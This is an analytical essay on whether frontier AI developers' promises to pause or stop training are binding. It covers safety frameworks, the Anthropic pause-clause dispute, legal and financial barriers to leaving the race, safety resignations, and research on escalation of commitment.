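At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The agreement makes no exception for cases where a rival moves first, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. None of the companies has clearly kept a promise this strong in its own policy.

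The frameworks that the companies published are less demanding. Companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | Promise to stop | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without them |
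| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Withhold a model that reaches a critical capability until managers approve the case that it is safe | It has said since February 2025 that its adoption of some measures may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | A danger that rival models already create may not count as unique |
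| xAI, August 2025 | Shut down a running system in an emergency, with no clear promise to stop training | Little, since there is no such promise to loosen |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay in two competitive situations | Rivals determine whether the promise applies |

OpenAI can use its exception only if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the change publicly, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions make the exception much narrower than Anthropic's present policy. Meta's wording is the easiest to overlook. It applies to models that uniquely enable a harm, so if three companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, it would apply to none of them.

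xAI's numerical limits are clear but lenient. One requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A precise threshold is easier to enforce than a vague one, but it gives little protection if the company sets it where its models already pass.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, because it allows the company to proceed when the absolute risk is high, as long as its marginal risk is small. Anthropic could reply that the promise let each company define intolerable risk for itself, but in that case the most absolute promise any of these companies signed commits them to very little.

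### One partial success

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, after the tests on its Astra model, is the best example of a stop clause halting training. However, OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clause contributed to the pause.

Anthropic's clause was in force for 29 months without any public sign that it stopped a run. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reports that its estimate had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. A clause can go unused because the safeguards are always ready in time, as they were for ASL-3, or because the company changes the rules first, as it did for the later levels.

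When Anthropic dropped the clause, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could recall only one case of an AI company's leader keeping an expensive promise about safety, when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. OpenAI's decision six months later counts against both claims, although Karnofsky could say that two weeks is too short to be significant.

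### The dispute over broken promises

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His main written evidence is an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause clause and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy".

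Hubinger now says that he was describing the text as it stood and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't change it. Habryka answers with an analogy in the discussion below Karnofsky's post. If he assured a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changed the policy a week later and shared them, the user would rightly feel deceived, even though the assurance was accurate when he gave it.

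Habryka has the better argument. The critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a rule the company could withdraw at any time did not answer that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example but accepts the wider complaint. He says much of the first version and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be.

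Other people made plans on that basis. When Habryka warned that China could steal the models of any American company that won the race, some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He had long told employees that no company could resist state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and says they mostly dismissed him. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic and its staff also used the commitments to deflect criticism and to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas agrees that the commitments played some role in recruitment.

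Whether Anthropic always intended an escape clause depends partly on whose intentions count. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky worked on, included one that let a company keep scaling if rivals' models posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Even Habryka says Karnofsky has been consistent about this.

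The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception, for extreme emergencies. The strongest evidence that the original promise was meant to be firm is the company's later description of it in version 3.1, which says the old policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Even the broader exception of 2024 applied only if a rival was passing a danger threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

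Several people have admitted mistakes, though not the same ones:

- Thomas says the way Anthropic and its employees described the commitments showed "pretty poor judgement", and includes himself.
- Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.
- Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He calls it a mistake to have expected a single clear line between safe and dangerous models, but thinks that dropping the pause clause was right.
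- Hubinger does not say that his comment was wrong. He does say that people should now expect less from such policies, because his case for them depended on governments turning them into law.

Karnofsky calls the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest change in version 3. That makes it difficult to accept Kaplan's denial that Anthropic was making "any kind of U-turn".

The critics mostly don't think Anthropic should have kept the clause. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund, who start out more sympathetic, reach a similar view. They consider three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it on paper and using the escape clause, or dropping it openly and explaining why. They prefer the third because the second would have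 given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk but justifies release will attract less attention. They welcome Anthropic's new risk reports, especially because these can cover models used only inside the company, but complain that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They suggest firmer promises that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

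### Why a promise weakens when it becomes expensive

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan that looks best in advance may not look best when it is time to carry it out. Many governments deal with one version of this problem by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, since a minister facing an election would be tempted to break a promise to keep inflation low.

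A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise to stop only while stopping costs less than withdrawing the promise would, in lost trust, departing staff and fines. If withdrawing it would cost $1 billion, the developer would go ahead with a short pause costing $200 million but not a long one costing $5 billion. The pauses that matter most for safety are likely to be the longest, and nothing makes the cost of withdrawing the promise rise to match them. That cost may even fall over time, because people who have seen one promise withdrawn are less shocked by the next.

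A company leader who believes that losing the lead would endanger the world has a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, to withdraw a promise to stop. This makes it less reassuring that leaders may care about more than profit.

A promise to stop can also distort the tests that trigger it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds, since any other finding could have forced the company to pause. He doesn't think the company's judgements were unreasonable. But that pressure gives outsiders a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's July decision to narrow the definition of a highly capable model, even though the company gave a sensible explanation.

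Karnofsky's answer is to set public goals that are ambitious but achievable, with embarrassment as the penalty for missing them. There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company completed a goal due on 1 January 2027, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Meeting this goal required far less sacrifice than a pause would, so it doesn't show that embarrassment would be enough to make Anthropic halt a training run.

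He also has a good argument against making promises impossible to change. The ASL-3 rules led Anthropic to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying its models, perhaps at the expense of duller security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Promises written years ahead will contain errors like this. Habryka described the resulting problem in a 2023 dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* If readers treat a company's predictions about what it will do as binding promises, the company will avoid saying anything definite. He suggested separate "Conditional Pause Commitments" stating when a company would stop and when it would resume.

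### What would make a promise hold

A promise to stop is more binding when someone else can enforce it, but Anthropic can change its policy without outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. A better arrangement would let the company correct mistakes but not decide alone, at short notice, that stopping has become too expensive.

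California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework. But developers choose their own thresholds and may remove a promise to stop as long as they explain why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 18 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year.

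The law may not cover every promise a company publishes. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore be harder to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds similar duties. The legislature first passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

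The European Union comes closest to a legal stop clause. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But they write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta has refused to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the underlying law, a far more serious penalty than California's.

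Outside auditors could address the pressure on testing by deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it follows its own procedures, but the reviewers don't judge whether its decisions were safe. It promises a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, though the Trust can now request one in other cases. The European code calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but neither they nor Anthropic's reviewers can halt a training run.

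A contract could give someone outside the company that power, or at least make withdrawal expensive. A developer might deposit several billion dollars with a trustee and lose the money if an agreed auditor found that it had trained past a threshold without the promised safeguards. The deposit would raise W in advance. A contract could also require six months' notice before the developer weakened a safeguard, so it could not change the rule just as a model approached the threshold. No existing AI law requires either measure, and a developer could adopt both without its rivals' agreement.

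If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can already require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so this power would not have applied to it.

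## Whether a developer can leave the race

A developer that promises to pause can withdraw the promise and resume training the next day. Leaving the race is harder to reverse, because a company that has dismissed its researchers and given up its computing power can't quickly get them back. The company also loses far more by leaving than by pausing, and much of what it gives up may go to its rivals.

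A developer can leave the race by closing, by continuing to sell its existing models without building stronger ones, by putting its money into safety research, or by joining another project. Employees can also leave while the company continues.

Of the ways to leave the race, closing the company is the hardest to arrange. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and a Delaware corporation normally needs a vote of both its board and its shareholders to dissolve. Executives can stop frontier training without either vote, on the same authority they use to start a training run.

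### What leaving would cost

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and adds that many of the commitments stretch years ahead. Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic's revenue reached $9 to $10 billion in 2025. At $517 billion, the deals would be worth more than fifty times that. They make sense only if sales keep growing very fast. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI's commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Outsiders don't know how much of either total is binding or what it would cost to cancel.

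The companies have not yet spent most of this money, so leaving could save some of it. Suppose a developer has already spent $40 billion on training. It owes $200 billion for computing over the next five years and expects to make a profit of $100 billion in that time if it stays. If it closes, other companies will take over its computing contracts at 80% of the price.

- Already spent on training: $40 billion, which is gone whether it leaves or stays.
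- Loss on the computing contracts: 20% × 200 = $40 billion.
- Profit given up: $100 billion.
- Cost of leaving: 40 + 100 = $140 billion.

The money already spent should not affect the decision, though it often does. If chips are scarce and others will pay full price for the developer's computing contracts, leaving the race costs only $100 billion. But the buyers would probably be companies still in the race. The developer could keep the chips from them by paying for the computing and not using it, which would raise the cost of leaving to $300 billion.

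When suppliers borrow to serve a developer, they and their lenders have a reason to resist its leaving the race. Oracle agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with computing reportedly worth $300 billion, and has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI left, Oracle would still owe its lenders. Suppliers can't forbid a developer to leave, but they can sue for what they are owed under their contracts, and their claims legally rank ahead of shareholders' claims.

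Selling shares to the public makes leaving harder still. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list. OpenAI has since delayed its listing until 2027 at the earliest (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*). New shareholders will have paid a price based on years of expected growth. Anthropic's value had reached $800 billion by April (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). Leaving the race would destroy most of that value. Adding this loss to the lost profit in the example would mostly be double counting, since a share price is largely a forecast of profit. But after a listing, the loss would fall on people's pensions as well as on founders and venture funds. A developer that might one day leave should tell investors so before they buy.

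### Whether directors may put safety first

American courts give directors some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, so their directors have to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

OpenAI's directors have an even stronger duty to safety. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, they required its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists this among Delaware's conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints and can remove the directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally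 requested two delays and met no resistance.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has not said publicly what counts as a safety decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving the field would qualify. It also notes that in September Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's board. The campaign found no sign that the committee had its own staff.

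At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, so in principle it could install a board that wanted to stop. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

The law therefore gives both boards considerable room to stop training, but their employees might not let them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days. The board had not been trying to leave the race, but a board that tried to could face the same revolt. California largely forbids employers to stop people from joining a competitor.

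### What happens to the models

A company that closes while it still has money could delete its model weights or give them to a custodian it trusts. In a bankruptcy, the people running it have to raise money for creditors, and the weights may be among the company's most valuable remaining assets. A developer that wants to keep its models away from careless buyers therefore has to leave the race before it runs out of money.

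A developer that leaves the race cannot recall weights that others already hold. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could have copied them. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. A clause in their agreement would once have ended Microsoft's commercial rights if OpenAI achieved AGI, but Willison (2026) found that the clause appeared to end in April. If OpenAI closed, Microsoft could probably keep using much of what OpenAI had built.

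### Selling old models and paying for safety research

A developer that stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones avoids many of these problems. It keeps its weights and can still use much of its computing power. But customers want the best model available. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that some start-ups were uneasy after the two companies merely promised to slow down.

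Suppose a developer takes in $30 billion in the year it stops, and its revenue halves every year as rivals overtake it. It would take in about $60 billion in total. If running the models uses half of that, the rest could pay 10,000 safety researchers $1 million a year each for three years. That is far more than anyone spends on safety research today. But large computing contracts could consume the whole sum, so this form of exit suits a developer that has few commitments or can cancel them cheaply.

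OpenAI's nonprofit seems better placed to pay for safety research because its stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about half a percent of the stake's value. The stake is worth that much only because investors expect OpenAI to keep racing, and the nonprofit could not lawfully sell shares while hiding a plan to leave the race. It would therefore have to sell gradually, long before any decision to stop.

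### OpenAI's promise to help a safer project

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise to leave the race. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement of how OpenAI now works, does not include the promise. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But the promise still formally stands, because the Charter on the company's website still included it in September, and Delaware's conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Desmarais therefore goes too far in concluding that OpenAI will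 no longer step aside. An attorney general could object if OpenAI deleted the promise, but would find it much harder to make OpenAI help a particular rival.

OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, a rival at about the same level would easily meet the two-year test, and Anthropic at least describes itself as safety-conscious. But the rival must also be likely to reach AGI before OpenAI, so the promise takes effect only if OpenAI admits that it is losing. OpenAI is unlikely to admit this when it has just raised money by saying it will win. The two companies would also need to cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

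OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise in its Charter. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, after the board removed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, testified that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to the American radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. He was "not excited" about it. The talks did not lead to a merger, and there is no public evidence that the directors thought they were applying the Charter.

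### Companies that gave up frontier training

Several smaller companies stopped trying to build leading models in 2024. All four in the table had commercial reasons, and none said it was leaving because the technology was too dangerous.

| Company | When | Why | What became of its people and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | It had not found a way to make its chatbot pay | Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the models, for about $650 million in all |
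| Adept | June 2024 | It did not want to keep raising money for its own models | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team, and licensed the technology |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Training had become too expensive | Google hired the two founders and some of the staff, with a licence reportedly part of a $2.7 billion deal |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2024 | A European language model was not enough of a business | It turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI |

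These cases show that a company can leave the race without ruining its investors, as long as a larger developer wants its people and technology. Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, which trains its own models, and Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer went on to help lead Google's Gemini. Only Inflection was arguably close to the frontier when it stopped, so these cases don't show how a leading developer would fare.

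Some competitors left the race, which makes it safer in some race models, but the remaining companies grew stronger. A developer leaving for safety reasons would have to turn down offers from companies still in the race, or find a buyer that had also stopped. It would then lose the payment that made leaving bearable for investors in the companies that left earlier.

### What resignations have achieved

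Individual employees have left over safety many times. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent AI with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded their team, to which it had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had. Less than two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman and later became more independent. It's impossible to say how much the resignations contributed to these changes, but the committee has since delayed models, which Leike had no power to do.

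Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed OpenAI's use of these agreements in May, the company dropped them and released former employees from those they had signed. This is the clearest case of a departure changing a company's behaviour. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project.

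Other people who left OpenAI stayed in the race. Amodei and Sutskever started rival developers, and Leike joined Anthropic, so their departures mostly moved talent between developers. Leaving also did not necessarily end their financial interest in OpenAI. Sutskever testified that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew 169 million views in five days, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He objected that the pressure to race would force it to do so later,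 so his resignation is better evidence of what an insider expected than of anything Anthropic had done.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Senator Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after the resignation he published his call for a slower pace. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him explaining that he had become convinced "over the last few months", so Coxon may have affected the timing of the call more than the decision to make it.

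Staying to object has had less publicity but probably more direct effect on the models. Kolter's committee delayed two releases because it had the power to. Ordinary researchers lack that power and can often do more by leaving, especially if respected colleagues who stay confirm what they say. Hubinger's agreement made Coxon much harder to dismiss as a disgruntled newcomer. Employees who mainly want to slow their company down should also ask how easily it can replace them and whether a rival will hire them next.

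### Rotblat and the bomb

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He thought the bomb was immoral but feared that Germany would build one, and he hoped the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he left in December. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

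Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He had an answer to their accusations, but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not persuade them to follow. The project tested a bomb seven months later, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

Scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project and objected had no more success than those who left. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first making the surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Truman did not see the petition before the attacks.

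Rotblat had more influence later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control in private. Many historians credit the conferences with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation gave him unusual moral authority, though it didn't achieve these results by itself. Coxon, by contrast, could explain his reasons publicly on the day he left.

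Rotblat's case is a reason to doubt that developers will stop once their rivals do. Most of his colleagues had also joined to beat Germany, but they carried on after Germany dropped out of the race. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. AI developers have similar reasons to continue, and they don't yet have Rotblat's reason for leaving, because their rivals are still racing.

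### Whether anyone can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody in the present system is placed to refuse. Developers can slow themselves but not each other. Outside evaluators can warn but not stop anything, investors mostly reward speed, and a government's authority ends at its borders. They don't think anyone intends this. In their view people have handed control away one delegation at a time, until nobody clearly has the job of stopping. They would believe a company's claim to be in control only if it gave a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or an admission that nobody has. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions.)

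OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee nearly passes this test. It has a named chair and has used its power twice, though OpenAI hasn't published when or why. Executives at OpenAI also stopped some training in August, and executives at Anthropic refused in February to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of the company's AI. The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk and telling federal agencies to stop using Claude.

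Anthropic survived that refusal and gained some customers who were boycotting ChatGPT. But OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore right that nobody can refuse on behalf of the industry, though if they also mean that nobody can refuse on behalf of one company, they are wrong.

The July attack exposed a different weakness. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". They had the power to recommend a halt but misjudged the danger, and more authority would not have corrected that mistake. For such cases, Rosenbacke and colleagues more usefully propose that developers publish how long each model takes to build and how long an independent team needs to check it.

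### Which exits are open

Google and Meta can leave the race most easily. They earn most of their money from advertising, so they could shut down frontier research and remain very profitable. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Google's parent company, so other shareholders could not outvote them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind does not have that control. Both companies would still lose staff to rivals and have computing capacity they no longer needed.

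| Form of exit | Who can decide | Who could most easily do it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | The board and shareholders | A small developer with few debts and a controlling owner |
| Selling existing models only | Executives or the board | Google and Meta, or a developer with flexible computing contracts |
| Turning to safety research | The board, with money that does not depend on new models | A company with other income, or a nonprofit that has already sold its shares |
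| Joining another project | Both boards, usually shareholders, and competition authorities | A smaller developer that a larger one wants to buy |
| Resigning | The employee | Anyone who can afford to lose unvested shares |

Anthropic and OpenAI could legally close, but their shareholders would have to give up an enormous amount of money. The companies could stop frontier training much sooner and keep selling their existing models, if their boards were willing to face the staff's reaction and could renegotiate enough of their computing contracts. Every new long-term contract makes this harder. Either company could keep the option open by negotiating a right to cancel computing meant for training while keeping what it needs to serve customers.

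## How to tell justified persistence from escalation of commitment

A developer can preserve its options to stop scaling and never use them. If it continues after a safety warning, it may have good reasons, or it may be showing escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing course because of what one has already invested or staked on it. The two can look identical from outside, and executives may not know which describes them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this problem for fifty years, mainly in companies with disappointing projects. Some of their best-known findings have held up poorly, but their work still suggests what to look for.

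### Throwing good money after bad

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of its two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that somebody else had already chosen. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

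*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves and saw it fail gave the same division 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who saw their choice succeed gave it 46%, or about $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the choice gave it less than $10 million on average, whatever the results. The students therefore invested most when their own choice had failed, and Staw thought they were trying to prove that they had been right.

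Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of money already spent. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that can't be recovered, so it should not affect the next decision. At Ohio University's theatre, they sold season tickets to 60 people at three randomly assigned prices. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, while those who had received a discount used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. In a separate questionnaire, 61 students imagined that they had paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more.

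Another of their questions is closer to an AI developer's situation. Students imagined running an airline company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last million. Of another 60 students, told that the company had spent nothing, only 10 would spend a million to begin. Students who imagined having already invested also put the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41% compared with 34%.

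That inflated estimate is the most worrying result for AI safety. A developer that has spent billions on its approach may sincerely think its safety methods are more promising than a newcomer would. The seven-point gap comes from students with nothing at stake, so it should not be applied to a real company, but it is a good reason to want risk estimates from people who have not invested in the developer's approach.

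### What later experiments found

Staw's result has proved hard to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reran his experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Their participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The replication left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down the reasons for their first choice, which may have made them more attached to it.

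Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek had also failed to find the effect when they changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Across their seven comparisons, people reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. More recent work casts less doubt on the effect. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they were responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

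Evidence for the sunk cost effect has held up somewhat better. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery, and only about a third of this came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. Arkes argued that people continue because they hate to seem wasteful, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of the three studies it tested.

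Researchers have proposed many other causes of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from more than three decades of research to compare these causes and the theories behind them. Sleesman also worked on a later review, which covered entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers caught in bad weather on Everest. One cause, which he calls positivity, appeared consistently across these settings. His example is an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for over a decade.

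Personal responsibility is the least secure of these explanations, given the failed replications. Critics can't assume that Altman or Amodei persists because he helped start the race. Optimism is a more plausible cause. It is also harder to notice, because a company needs a lot of optimism to attempt anything difficult.

### When persistence is reasonable

The management scholar Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that many supposed cases of escalation are dilemmas rather than errors. If the feedback is ambiguous, a person who continues has not ignored the evidence. The students in Staw's experiment could not tell which division would earn more from additional funding. When Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek put a similar question to 127 students, 78 said they wanted more information.

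Bowen's objection applies to much of the evidence about AI. OpenAI could not establish whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and reviewers disagreed about Anthropic's July models. A developer that continues after warnings this ambiguous may be making a defensible judgement. But developers partly control how ambiguous the evidence is, and one that declines to run a better test, or redacts the most informative results, deserves much less benefit of the doubt.

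Continuing can also make sense when starting would not have. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. Suppose a plane will cost $10 million to develop and will bring in $4 million. A company should not start the project, but once it has spent $9 million it should finish, because spending the last $1 million will bring in $4 million. This weakens the radar experiment as evidence, because the students who had already invested needed only $1 million more to get a $10 million plane. In the other versions, $1 million bought only a $1 million plane, or a $10 million plane cost the full $10 million. The theatre tickets and ski trips are better evidence, since the price paid did not change what people would get.

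A further defence comes from the theory of real options, which applies ideas from finance to business investments. A financial option gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price, without any duty to do so. Similarly, a company can make a small investment now, learn from it, and decide later whether to make a large one. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and reveals whether a product works, which has a 40% chance. A working product earns $100 million, and launching one that doesn't work loses $100 million. If the company drops every failure, the trial is worth:

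- 0.4 × 100 − 10 = $30 million.

Amodei claims that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which is also a business argument for continuing to build them. If researchers learn from each new model how to make the next one safe, a developer might be right to continue even though it can't yet show that the whole project will succeed.

Strict stopping rules also have drawbacks. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* presents a model in which signals are noisy, and finds that greater uncertainty can sometimes make commitment more effective than flexibility. A company that reacts to every bad signal will drop some good projects. Safety tests are noisy too, so a developer that halted after every alarm would often halt unnecessarily. How much that matters depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed danger.

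### An option that nobody will use

The $30 million above assumes that the company really will drop a failure. If it never does, the same trial is worth:

- 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 − 10 = −$30 million.

With these numbers, the trial is worth running only if the company would drop a failure more than half the time. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) make the general point that spending money in stages gives a company flexibility only if it can and will stop between stages.

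They expect companies to find this hard because of what they call the "impossibility of proving failure". The owner of a share option watches a market price they can't influence, and the option expires on a fixed date. A research project has no such price or date. A missed target shows only that this team failed with this budget by this date. Someone can always propose more time, another method or a different market. These proposals are often sensible, and some lead to discoveries, but a project that can keep changing its aims indefinitely never reaches a point where it has failed.

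A project's managers also see it differently from its funders. An executive with twenty projects can lose one without much harm, but the project's manager may lose a career. Adner and Levinthal heard of one technology company that kept a "death row" of projects it had formally decided to end, many of which kept getting reprieves.

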